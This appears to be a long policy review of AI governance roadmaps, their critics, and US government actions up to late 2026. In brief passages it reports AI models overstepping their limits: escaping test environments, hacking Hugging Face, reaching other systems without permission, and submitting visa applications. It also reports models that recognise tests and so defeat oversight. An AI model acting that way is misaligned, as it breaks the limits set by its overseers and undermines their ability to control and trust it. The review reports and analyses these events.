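This version of Plan S would let people keep using existing AI, as would MIRI's draft. Kokotajlo considers Plan S much more reasonable than Plans C or D, and thinks its main advantage is that it avoids the social upheaval in Plan A. He thinks that even if AI development halted now, people would keep finding new uses for existing models, leading to 20 years of change comparable to the arrival of the internet.

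He prefers Plan A mainly because it makes faster progress towards a point where the deal is no longer needed, but he cites a chance of about 15% that it would end in total catastrophe and compares it to playing Russian roulette with everyone. The choice between A and S depends heavily on which would last longer politically. Governments would have to give up more of AI's benefits under Plan S, but under Plan A they would have to manage a far more complicated agreement while most of their citizens lost their jobs.

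### Would the two countries want the deal, and keep it?

China is behind in AI, so an enforced tie might suit it. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders don't see it that way yet, because they expect to overtake the United States in the long run. They might change their minds if they decided that superintelligence was close and that America's advantage in compute would last. He thinks the United States is probably less likely than China to want a deal, because it is ahead.

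He gives American leaders three reasons to want an agreement anyway: they could lose control of AI, somebody could use it to become a dictator, or a frightened rival could start a war. The project has run about 100 war games, in which players acting for the two countries quite often agreed to shut AI down. They usually agreed too late, after a superintelligent system had escaped human control. The games show what participants consider plausible, not what governments will do, but they are a good argument for preparing an agreement before a crisis.

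Inspections can show whether a country is keeping a deal, but they don't give it a reason to keep it. New START and the Iran nuclear agreement both provided for inspections, and both ended when a government no longer wanted to be bound. Kokotajlo argues that breaking Plan A would do a country more harm every year, as countries came to depend on data centres that their rivals could destroy. He also expects hundreds of officials to stay in constant contact, as American and Soviet officials did when they were allies in the Second World War. These incentives would discourage a government from leaving over a minor dispute, but they would be much weaker for a leader who expected superintelligence to bring permanent dominance or who thought the other side was about to leave first.

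The agreement would also need a way to make decisions. 1a3orn argues that Plan A is only half a deal, because it explains in detail how governments would watch and threaten each other's compute but contains no decision procedures. China might consider a new training method safe while the United States wanted to ban it, or one of them might want to raise the capability limit a year before the other. Kokotajlo admits that the authors "sort of handwave" over the negotiations and how much power each country would have. MIRI's draft gives both countries vetoes, which creates its own problems but at least settles what happens when they disagree. The authors have called 1a3orn's criticism of Plan A constructive, but this objection still stands.

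### Krier's case against a grand plan

Krier thinks Plan A fixes too much in advance, and he compares it to central planning. He would mostly rely on trial and error, with precautions for a few narrow dangers such as biological weapons. The authors reply that a race would leave at most a few months for trying out ways to make AI safe, whereas their plan would allow ten years. They also say it has no central planner and would use tradable permits and competition between companies wherever possible.

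They are right that AI research would have much more time for trial and error under Plan A. Their reply is less convincing about institutions, because governments would have to introduce compulsory publication, chip controls and foreign data centres near the start, and these would be difficult to reverse if they worked badly. Krier also notes that if developers had paused at GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, researchers would now know much less about how AI works. The authors agree and say this is why they would pause only after reaching the most capable AI that people can still control, which answers his objection to stopping too early.

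He also worries that the plan's network monitors and the power to shut down most training compute could help a repressive state, and that inspectors looking for violations of the deal might not notice abuses of power. The authors reply that the American president can already take control of a company's production under the Defense Production Act, or use export controls to block the release of a model. With public research logs, citizens and foreign governments could see more of what the president can see now.

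Some readers thought this reasoning was too hasty. One pointed out that a president who uses existing powers may lose political support and be defeated in court. An author then acknowledged that Plan A would make governments more involved in AI than they are today, and that this is a real disadvantage for anyone who expects them to behave badly.

The reply works better for a democracy than for China. Publishing research might reveal a hidden bias in an AI system, but Chinese citizens would have little power to make their government remove it. Plan A would also help Chinese companies reach the frontier, which would make war less likely but give an authoritarian government more capable AI. Krier also asks what would happen to Taiwan, which the reply does not address.

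The tone of the response also drew complaints. The authors accused Krier of seriously misrepresenting their plan, but several readers thought many of the supposed misrepresentations were ordinary disagreements. The readers seem to be right about some of these, such as whether compulsory publication leaves room for experiment, which is a matter of judgement.

### What if superintelligence is not near?

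Plan A would be hard to justify if superintelligence were many decades away. Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. He points out that the length of coding tasks AI can complete has grown exponentially for years, and that predictions that progress was about to stop have repeatedly been wrong. He also extrapolates revenue. AI that could do nearly every job might earn about $40 trillion a year, and Anthropic's revenue would reach $10 trillion in two years if it kept growing at its recent rate.

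Kokotajlo doesn't expect Anthropic's revenue to keep growing that fast, so this is the weakest of his arguments. The trend in coding is more relevant because AI research involves a lot of programming. But it is still uncertain how quickly an automated researcher would lead to superintelligence.

Krier doubts this last step. He expects superintelligence to look different from what the authors imagine, and he doesn't expect it to arrive in a sudden, uncontrollable leap. They reply that they expect a continuous acceleration over months or years. This doesn't settle the disagreement, because even a smooth acceleration could be too fast for governments.

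Krier also rejects the economic forecasts. He thinks the authors move too quickly from AI that can perform a task to robots that are reliable, legal to use and ready to replace almost all workers. One of their boldest forecasts is that the dividend will rise from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. That is a 64-fold increase, while an economy that doubled every year would grow only fourfold over the same two years.

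The authors referred Krier to their longer economic arguments, and one of them suggested he does not really believe in superintelligence. Other readers objected that people can expect extremely capable AI and still think it will change the economy more slowly. This disagreement matters most for the dividend and the forecasts about jobs. A system could escape human control long before it replaced most workers, so slower economic change would not remove the main reason for the plan.

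A false alarm would do more harm than Alexander suggests when he writes that none of this really matters if AI brings only a few impressive innovations in the 2040s. Companies would have given up trade secrets, and governments would have gained new powers over chips and research that they might be slow to return.

### Starting with one country

Richard Ngo, who wrote the critique *Selective optimism*, has argued that each country's domestic concerns might influence its AI policy more than international rivalry does. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he basically agrees. Many Americans already want strict rules whatever China does, and he now thinks the scenario should have begun with American regulation, followed by talks if China raced ahead. This is a substantial change, because in the published plan the slowdown depends on a deal with China.

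One rule he suggests would let frontier companies use no more than 20% of their compute for research and training and reserve the rest for serving customers. He estimates they now use perhaps half for research and training, and that the rule might slow progress by 25% to 50%. It would probably slow China too, because Chinese developers copy many American methods and train their models on the outputs of American ones.

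The project has since worked on how to check compliance with such a rule. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Companies could begin this without a treaty, and the reports would make any later promise to slow down easier to believe. Lifland argues that almost any slowdown short of switching off the chips would need such reports, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on unmonitored compute.

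A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, gave an example in which a company cuts the share of its compute that goes to making AI more capable from 66% to 20%, and uses 51% to serve customers. Auditors would have to decide which research counts as making AI more capable, and a company could try to disguise it as other work. Dean and Larsen think basic reporting would not withstand such cheating, but that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to detect whether a company had made a cut as large as the one in the example, but not to find a small secret project.

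## What do critics of these plans recommend instead?

The plans would control how fast AI advances by auditing companies' compute, pausing development at a set level of capability, or banning superintelligence. Many critics think governments should pay more attention to how people use AI, who profits from it, and how well society copes when it goes wrong. Others think governments should mostly leave the industry alone.

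### Resilience before restriction

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, sort responses to AI by whether people take two things seriously: AI's power to transform society, and the bottlenecks, such as regulation and slow-moving organisations, that lie between a new ability and its effects. In their view, many AI chief executives take only AI's power seriously, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI. Other people take only the bottlenecks seriously and try to protect existing jobs and professions from change.

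Kapoor and colleagues illustrate their approach with medicine. Enthusiasts say superintelligence will quickly cure nearly all diseases, while sceptics answer that clinical trials take years, however fast AI discovers drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptics about trials but ask whether regulators could speed up testing, for instance by doing more of it in computer simulations. They have founded a non-profit, STABL, to study such questions. They also want to make societal resilience central, because they consider it the most neglected defence against AI risks.

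Narayanan and Kapoor first set out much of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. The benefits of electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity figures, because factories had to change their layout and working methods. Similarly, about 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures are more than two years old and can't show how fast AI is spreading today.

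Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences belong where people use AI, not inside the model. For example, a model can't distinguish a request for a marketing email from a request for one meant to steal passwords, so training it to refuse would either block honest users or miss criminals. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work no matter who wrote the message. For biological weapons, the equivalent defences are screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

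These critics oppose nonproliferation, which they define as limiting control of powerful AI to a few people or organisations through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models. They argue that the necessary knowledge is already widespread and that falling costs would force governments to adopt ever harsher controls. They also argue that relying on a few models would create a shared weakness, as relying on Microsoft Windows did in the 2000s, when computer worms spread through machines with the same flaws.

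These critics call AI that turns against its developers a speculative risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth, until better measurements settled the matter. They would not base policy on probabilities like those from the Delphi panel, because there are no similar past events to calculate them from.

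Other critics reject the idea of superintelligence more bluntly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace it to 1990s science fiction and call its continuing influence on debate a scandal. This history is weak evidence against the idea, since an idea that comes from fiction can still be right.

### What changed after 2025

The main claim, that institutions set the pace of AI's effects, has not changed. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explained that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable. They said their main claim would still hold if AI began to improve itself, because many limits on its power lie outside the technology.

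Their attitude to some restrictions has softened. In 2025 they told policymakers to reject nonproliferation, and listed export controls on hardware as an example of it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), they called American chip controls "a modest intervention" about which reasonable people can disagree. They also accepted that testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare, and stressed that slow adoption offers no protection from attackers, who can use a new tool without first reorganising a company.

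By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues expected AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and took seriously the possibility that AI could automate AI research. They think progress has been much faster on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced. Such results go out of date within months, so the tests need to be repeated with newer models, which the team plans to do. Much of AI research consists of coding and other checkable work, so AI could speed it up a lot even if it couldn't write a good paper alone.

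The claim that resilience is neglected also needs some qualification. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports a $25 billion commitment to societal resilience from the OpenAI Foundation, 2,500 times Schmidt Sciences' first round of grants for safety science. But the money may not all be spent, and much of the work falls to public bodies. Kapoor and Narayanan want AI-assisted security tests for schools, hospitals and power grids, which often have weak defences. They blame slow progress partly on the American government, because resilience requires many agencies to cooperate, whereas the president can restrict a company with a single order.

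### Could resilience come too late?

Narayanan and Kapoor say AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. But safety researchers can point to the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face before anyone had deployed it. Hospitals and banks also can't prepare for models that developers are still using only internally.

A second disagreement is about trust. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to try AI on minor tasks before giving it important ones, so a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would soon be switched off. Such trials would catch a clumsy system, but not one that behaves well until it has more power. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem and note that testers can look inside a model and use other AI to help catch it. Engineers may be able to solve it, but so far models that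 recognise tests have made any success hard to confirm.

Organisations may also be less cautious than the argument assumes. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no examples of rapid AI adoption in consequential tasks. But Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warn in *Load-Bearing* (2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that AI is rapidly becoming integral to America's critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to protect against the risks. They recommend a resilience agenda, as Kapoor and colleagues do, but their warning casts doubt on one of the original reasons for it.

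Groups such as MIRI object mainly that resilience only helps with disasters that leave people able to recover. A hospital can restore its records after a cyberattack, but nobody could restore human control after losing it to a superintelligence. Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that nobody has shown this danger to be real, and that stronger infrastructure would also make a takeover harder. Their answer seems true of current AI systems, but it is much less reassuring about a system that could find weaknesses faster than people could repair them.

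Some critics reject a plan's reasoning but accept its policies. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, calls it deeply wrong to treat AI as a tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. Its author still thinks the policy conclusions may be correct, because a country facing such an abnormal technology must not slow its own defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks.

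### The People's AI Action Plan

In July 2025, just before the White House published its AI Action Plan, the AI Now Institute and more than 90 other organisations launched a rival plan. AI Now researches the power of technology companies. The other organisations include unions, civil rights organisations, consumer groups and environmental campaigns. AI Now's co-executive director, Sarah Myers West, later put the number of organisations at over 100.

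The coalition bases its proposals on harms it says AI already causes, such as unfair decisions in policing and immigration, worse jobs, and pollution from data centres. It wants good jobs, clean and affordable energy, safe online spaces for children and relief from technology monopolies. It also wants teachers, workers, health staff and affected communities to decide where AI is used, with the power to rule out some uses completely. National Nurses United, for example, supports AI that improves care but opposes trying untested systems on patients.

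The coalition behind the People's AI Action Plan leaves the details of legislation to its members, whose demands differ. Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Demands a People’s AI Action Plan* calls for structural separation, fair access to computing power, and data portability, which lets customers take their data to a competitor. Structural separation stops a company from competing with businesses that depend on a service it owns, as a cloud provider does when it also sells its own AI models. On the labour side, the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, has since urged Congress to act and praised bills on civil rights, workplace surveillance and labour market data.

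The coalition's launch statement attacks the White House and the AI industry but doesn't mention superintelligence or criticise AI safety groups. The nearest thing to an objection to those groups' agenda comes from AI Now itself. *AI Now 2025 Landscape Report* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) has a section called "The AGI Mythology". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. According to a summary by the Digital Government Hub, the report argues that stories about AGI, national competition and inevitable progress hide structural harms and market concentration. It recommends antitrust enforcement, stronger labour power and regulation. The AI Now Institute adds that AI can disempower the public whether or not it works well.

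If these critics are right, a campaign against superintelligence could help the companies it opposes by repeating their claim that their products will soon be all-powerful. This is a fair warning, but it doesn't show that the claim is false, because a company can exaggerate a danger to impress investors and still be building something dangerous.

Safety organisations can reply that the coalition's measures would do little to reduce the largest risks. A law against workplace surveillance would not stop someone from stealing a model's weights, and breaking up a large company could add competitors to the race to build powerful AI. The Delphi panel rated competitive dynamics and power centralisation almost equally severe, which gives both sides some support. Antitrust law alone cannot easily reduce both risks, because more competitors may spread power but may also intensify the race.

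The two movements already overlap. The American Federation of Teachers and Public Citizen belong to the People's coalition and, like PauseAI and ControlAI, have endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Ekō, another coalition member, collected signatures for the Statement on Superintelligence. *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (Nagle, 2026) describes a lawsuit by four non-profits, including Public Citizen, that cites cyberattacks and catastrophic risks. Both movements also get the same response in Washington. The AI Now Institute's *Trump’s AI action plan to mix tech industry wishlist with culture war* quotes the institute's other co-executive director, Amba Kak, who predicted that officials would answer "But what about China?" when asked about jobs, air and water.

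The People's coalition and the supporters of "normal technology" have partly compatible views. A review in the legal journal Jotwell notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not apply to laws against present harms such as deepfakes, job losses and environmental damage. The two worry more about inequality and surveillance than about a rogue superintelligence. But Kapoor and colleagues want institutions to change so that people can benefit from AI, while some of the coalition's members mainly want to keep AI out of their workplaces.

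### Do safety rules protect the largest companies?

Supporters of freer markets worry more about government control of AI companies than about the companies themselves. In Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, the interviewer suggests to the safety researcher David Krueger that enforcing strict limits on AI would give governments extraordinary authority over information and private business, and could conflict with the First Amendment. The interviewer also argues that heavy regulation tends to stifle innovation and concentrate power in the companies with the best political connections. Large companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff more easily than start-ups can.

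Critics usually recommend letting competition reward safe products and regulating only when a specific harm appears. Kapoor and Narayanan do not oppose regulation, but their history of computing supports part of this case. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. The restrictions would have weakened the security the government was trying to protect, but courts and later administrations undid them, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

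Their example of self-driving cars only partly supports the free-market side. Waymo, which had a cautious safety culture, did better than Cruise and Uber, which took more risks. But Cruise fell behind largely because a regulator took away its licence, so market competition explains only part of the result. Social media companies faced less regulation and neglected safety, partly because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. Some harms from AI will be just as hard to trace.

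In a debate between conservative think tanks over whether to leave AI to the market, the Washington Examiner's *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous* (2026) argues that markets don't always work for ordinary Americans, and that conservatives have traditionally passed laws to protect families, wages and national security. *Radical Optionality* accepts that the market argument has some merit, but warns that delay is also risky when experts disagree about what AI will do. It favours measures that keep a government's options open.

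How far safety rules would entrench large companies depends on how much training compute triggers them. A training run at MIRI's upper limit would cost about $1 million. If cost rises in proportion to compute, MIRI's monitoring would begin at about $10,000, so it would affect universities and very small companies. A rule that began at PauseAI's limit of 10²⁵ operations would affect only training runs costing about $10 million or more. The entrenchment argument is therefore strong against MIRI's draft and fairly weak against rules for a handful of frontier developers. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid part of the problem by preferring liability to licences, though their mandatory tests would still cost money.

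MIRI would probably accept the cost to small companies because it thinks the alternative could be extinction. Someone who doubts that danger has little reason to agree. Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that, however large the risk, a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject. Safety groups can answer that building superintelligence would impose a risk on everyone, including people who never agreed to it.

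### Measures that make sense on every view

Narayanan and Kapoor favour "no regret" measures, which would be useful whether or not superintelligence is near. These include early warning systems, reports of serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. They also favour legal protection for outside researchers who test AI systems, and say that both sides of the superintelligence debate support this, as well as audits and transparency. The Future of Life Institute already asks for incident reports and a whistleblower programme, and the Singapore Consensus includes much of the same work under resilience.

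The People's coalition should find these measures useful too, since workers and patients can't challenge a harmful system if they don't know how it works. Supporters of freer markets would be the hardest to persuade, especially about compulsory audits. They have less reason to object to better security for hospitals and power grids, or to legal protection for researchers, because neither requires a company to ask permission before building something.

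Screening DNA orders is perhaps the best example, because it works whether an attacker's instructions came from a chatbot, a textbook or a misaligned AI system. It imposes some costs on DNA suppliers but places no requirements on AI developers.

### Measures that help on one view and harm on another

Other measures look good or bad depending on whether people can keep control of advanced AI:

| Measure | If people can keep control | If AI could escape control |
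|---|---|---|
| Releasing open-weight models | Spreads power and gives defenders better tools | Puts dangerous models beyond recall |
| Encouraging more AI developers | Weakens monopolies and avoids a single point of failure | Adds to the race and gives inspectors more to watch |
| Sharing authority among several regulators | Limits the damage if one regulator makes a mistake | Could leave nobody able to stop a dangerous project |
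| Removing dangerous knowledge from models | Takes useful abilities away from defenders | Makes misuse and sabotage harder |
| Licensing the training of new models | Protects large companies from competition | Lets officials stop a dangerous project early |

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend promoting competition and open models, but admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. That is sensible for policies a government can reverse, such as how it divides work among regulators. It doesn't work well for open-weight models, because even if a government blocked further releases, it could not recall the models already released.

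Both sides' arguments rely on the short delay before open-weight models catch up with closed ones. Kapoor and Narayanan say the delay is a few months at most, so restrictions can achieve little and governments should use the time to strengthen their defences. MIRI can use the same fact to argue that controlling a model after training is too late, and that the only reliable way to keep a dangerous ability from spreading is not to create it. On either view, restricting open-weight releases alone is hard to defend as a lasting solution.

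Holding back open-weight models could still be useful as a temporary measure. Developers could run the pre-release tests that the Singapore Consensus recommends, and hold back only a model that would give attackers substantial new help. Hospitals, software companies and DNA suppliers would then have some months to prepare. Most open-weight models would remain available to researchers and small companies, although somebody would have to decide how much help to attackers is too much.

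## Have governments acted on the recommendations?

Governments have adopted several measures that roadmaps recommend, but this alone does not show that the roadmaps persuaded anyone. Officials may have wanted the measure already, taken the idea from a company, or reacted to an alarming incident. Four questions help to judge influence:

- Who asked first? A proposal that appeared after officials had finished drafting cannot have shaped their text.
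- How closely does the official text follow the proposal? Many people want more testing of AI, so a shared aim means little. A shared definition or an unusual mechanism means more.
- Do officials cite the proposal? They rarely do, and they sometimes cite a document only to support a decision they had already made.
- Who else wanted the same thing? If a large AI company and a small charity made the same request, the charity may have made no difference.

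Advocacy groups have a reason to claim credit, because donors want results, so their own accounts of their influence are fairly weak evidence.

### What organisations asked Washington for

The US AI Action Plan is a useful test case because the government released the advice it received. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy got 10,068 submissions in early 2025. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, used AI to extract their recommendations and summarised them in *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025).

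About 93% of the submissions came from individuals. Over 90% of those were very short, negative and without substance, and about 95% concerned copyright. The institute therefore focused on 721 submissions from organisations and counted 4,784 recommendations. It gives no error rate for the AI's work, so small differences between topics deserve little weight.

| Type of organisation | What it emphasised more than others did |
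|---|---|
| Think tanks | Security and export controls |
| Universities | Basic science and infrastructure |
| Advocacy organisations | Ethics, civil rights, data and intellectual property |
| Professional societies | Standards, regulation and healthcare |
| Industry associations | Infrastructure and deregulation |
| Frontier AI developers | Global engagement, infrastructure and deregulation |
| Other AI companies | Government procurement and AI's effects on markets |

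Unlike other organisations, frontier developers tended to avoid ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks. Infrastructure was among the most popular topics, with 1,129 recommendations, but 721 (coincidentally also the number of organisations) concerned security and 605 concerned evidence about AI's risks. A recommendation could count under several topics. The requests about risk included standard tests for frontier models, incident reporting, and research on interpretability (how AI systems work internally).

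The Future of Life Institute wanted to make grid access depend on security. The idea was fairly unusual, but IFP found a group of similar recommendations from others that would tie security to subsidised energy or export licences.

Companies and safety groups also made some of the same requests. *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* (Lima-Strong, 2025) collected submissions that organisations had released or shared. Anthropic wanted the US AI Safety Institute to help vet AI systems for national security risks, and wanted wider export controls on chips. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a non-profit, wanted full funding for the same government institute. Google and OpenAI asked the federal government to override state AI laws.

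### How much of this reached the Action Plan?

The White House published the 23-page plan in July 2025. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it incorporates many of the ideas in the submissions. The table compares some of the safety groups' requests with CSET's summary of the plan:

| Request | What the plan contains |
|---|---|
| Mandatory testing of frontier models (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Government testing for national security risks, in partnership with developers |
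| Location checks on advanced chips (Center for AI Safety Action Fund) | A proposal to explore them |
| Compulsory reports of security incidents (Future of Life Institute) | Standards for responding to incidents, and a centre for sharing information about threats |
| Figures on how far AI could replace workers (Future of Life Institute) | Continuous evaluation of AI's effect on jobs |
| Export controls on advanced models (Future of Life Institute) | Support for open-weight models, and a programme to export American AI to allies |
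| Easier immigration for AI specialists (Center for AI Safety Action Fund) | Nothing |
| A moratorium on systems that could escape human control (Future of Life Institute) | Nothing |

The plan covers several subjects that safety groups raised but includes few binding requirements. The clearest exception is biosecurity, where it would require every institution that receives federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen customers' orders, and it calls for ways to enforce this. The requirement falls on laboratories and DNA suppliers, so AI companies had little reason to oppose it.

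Safety groups can't claim much credit for the testing proposal in the White House's AI Action Plan. The plan assigns the work to an existing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly called the AI Safety Institute, and Anthropic had also asked for such testing. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) welcomed this proposal and those on interpretability and incident response, but warned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out.

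The best evidence of influence is for less dramatic proposals. *What's Progress and What's Not in the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (Stephenson, Langevin and colleagues, 2025) compares the plan with ideas promoted by their employer, the Federation of American Scientists. One is the focused research organisation, which tackles a well-defined scientific problem that is too large for one laboratory and not immediately profitable. The federation first published on the idea in 2020, and Stephenson and colleagues believe the plan was the US government's first explicit support for it. The plan's "toolbox" to help agencies buy AI also closely resembles one the federation had recommended. The proposals came early and are fairly distinctive, which suggests influence, but the federation is judging its own success and neither proposal is mainly about preventing dangerous AI.

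Companies were probably more successful on state laws. The plan recommends that agencies consider a state's AI rules when they decide on funding. CSET notes that this resembles requests from several large companies, but also a moratorium on state AI regulation that had already been proposed in Congress. The Senate had removed that moratorium from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Bullock doubted that the funding threat would achieve much, because he could find no significant source of federal AI money going to states.

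President Trump signed three executive orders on the day the plan came out, covering permits for data centres, exports of American AI, and ideological bias in AI that the government buys. The Future of Life Institute had also asked for AI free of ideological agendas, but this was already one of the administration's causes. In May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements to use eight companies' AI on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI and national security, which fits the plan's aim of faster military adoption. Stephenson and colleagues had warned that the plan would remain aspirational without money, staff and deadlines, and that budget cuts were working against it. A more detailed procedure for testing frontier models came only in June 2026, after a new model had alarmed the White House.

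### State laws and the attempt to override them

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for national AI legislation. It has since described their main topics as children, communities, creators, free speech, innovation and the workforce, a list that does not include loss of control or catastrophic misuse. The White House also asked Congress to pre-empt state regulation, which means overriding state laws with federal ones.

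*Statement* (Jones, 2026), a response from the Future of Life Institute, describes this as the latest of several attempts at pre-emption. After the Senate vote, congressional leaders tried to put pre-emption into the annual defence bill in November 2025. The White House then issued an executive order in December, which Jones considers fairly weak without support from Congress. Michael Kleinman, the institute's head of US policy, called pre-emption without meaningful safeguards a "handout to Big Tech". Kleinman is a campaigner, but Google and OpenAI had asked for pre-emption a year earlier.

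Meanwhile, states had passed binding laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers. New York followed in December with a similar law, the RAISE Act.

The California law does well on the four questions. Lima-Strong found that Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, had already asked the federal government for incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Newsom's office said the law built on an expert report he had commissioned. The law is much milder than a licensing requirement or a pause, and milder than SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed.

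### Testing under secret rules

The White House became more interested in safety after Anthropic developed Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that the company chose not to release broadly. Hardin (2026), in *White House working group on AI*, writes that Trump expressed some support for a "kill switch" once the threat to the financial system was clear. The Future of Life Institute had asked for off-switches more than a year earlier. But even Hardin, who works for the institute, calls Mythos the "wakeup call", so the model probably mattered more than the recommendation.

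On 4 May the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a working group on AI that could oversee testing before release. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute called the idea "enormously encouraging" and asked for a review process "with real teeth".

The eventual order contained no working group by that name, and officials nearly abandoned it. According to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, the White House invited top AI executives to a signing in late May, then abruptly postponed it. Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June. The full order, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out this procedure:

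1. Security agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and set a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models exceed it. These become "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

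All of this is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence. The order is narrower than the Action Plan, which proposed tests for chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons risks as well as cyberattacks. It also doesn't require anyone to test whether a model might escape human control, the main worry of many groups that wanted testing.

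The 30-day period suggests that industry influenced the order's text. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final figure is about four-fifths of the way from 90 to 14. Officials may have had other reasons for the change, but no safety group can offer evidence this specific that it influenced the order.

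The system soon began to seem less voluntary. In July, the CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people who said officials were deciding which organisations could use the newest models. The administration had also asked OpenAI to restrict access to GPT-5.6. An official replied that the White House does not give approvals for private companies' releases.

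Outsiders could not easily check either account, because the White House finalised the testing framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Conner called the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026). It was still unclear which models the framework covered, who could see it, and whether a developer could share its models with foreign governments.

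Secrecy may also favour large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. This supports the free-market critics' warning that safety rules can entrench big companies, although the cause here is secrecy more than testing.

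The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director has the authority both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, carry out independent assessments, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. The federation also wants published criteria for trusted partners. Both changes seem compatible with keeping the tests secret, which is reasonable if they could help an attacker.

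### The White House accord

In September 2026 the administration turned to a voluntary agreement with companies. Models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently got out of their test environments or reached other organisations' systems without permission. On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of protection:

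- controls on a model's abilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team to check that those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board to oversee the others

Many roadmaps include outside audits, but the accord does not legally require them. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei described it as only "a start". According to the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

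Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The government's term now covers both ordinary AI systems and the hypothetical ones that the Statement on Superintelligence would prohibit, so anyone drafting a ban will need to define which systems it covers.

A government task force called the Super Intelligence Force started work in October and told AI companies to report rogue behaviour by their models, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Safety groups had wanted incident reports for years, but here too a specific failure seems to have prompted officials to act. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) explains that the task force's first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications.

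The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to form their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the first deadline long before an audit showed whether its safeguards worked.

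### Bills to ban or license frontier AI

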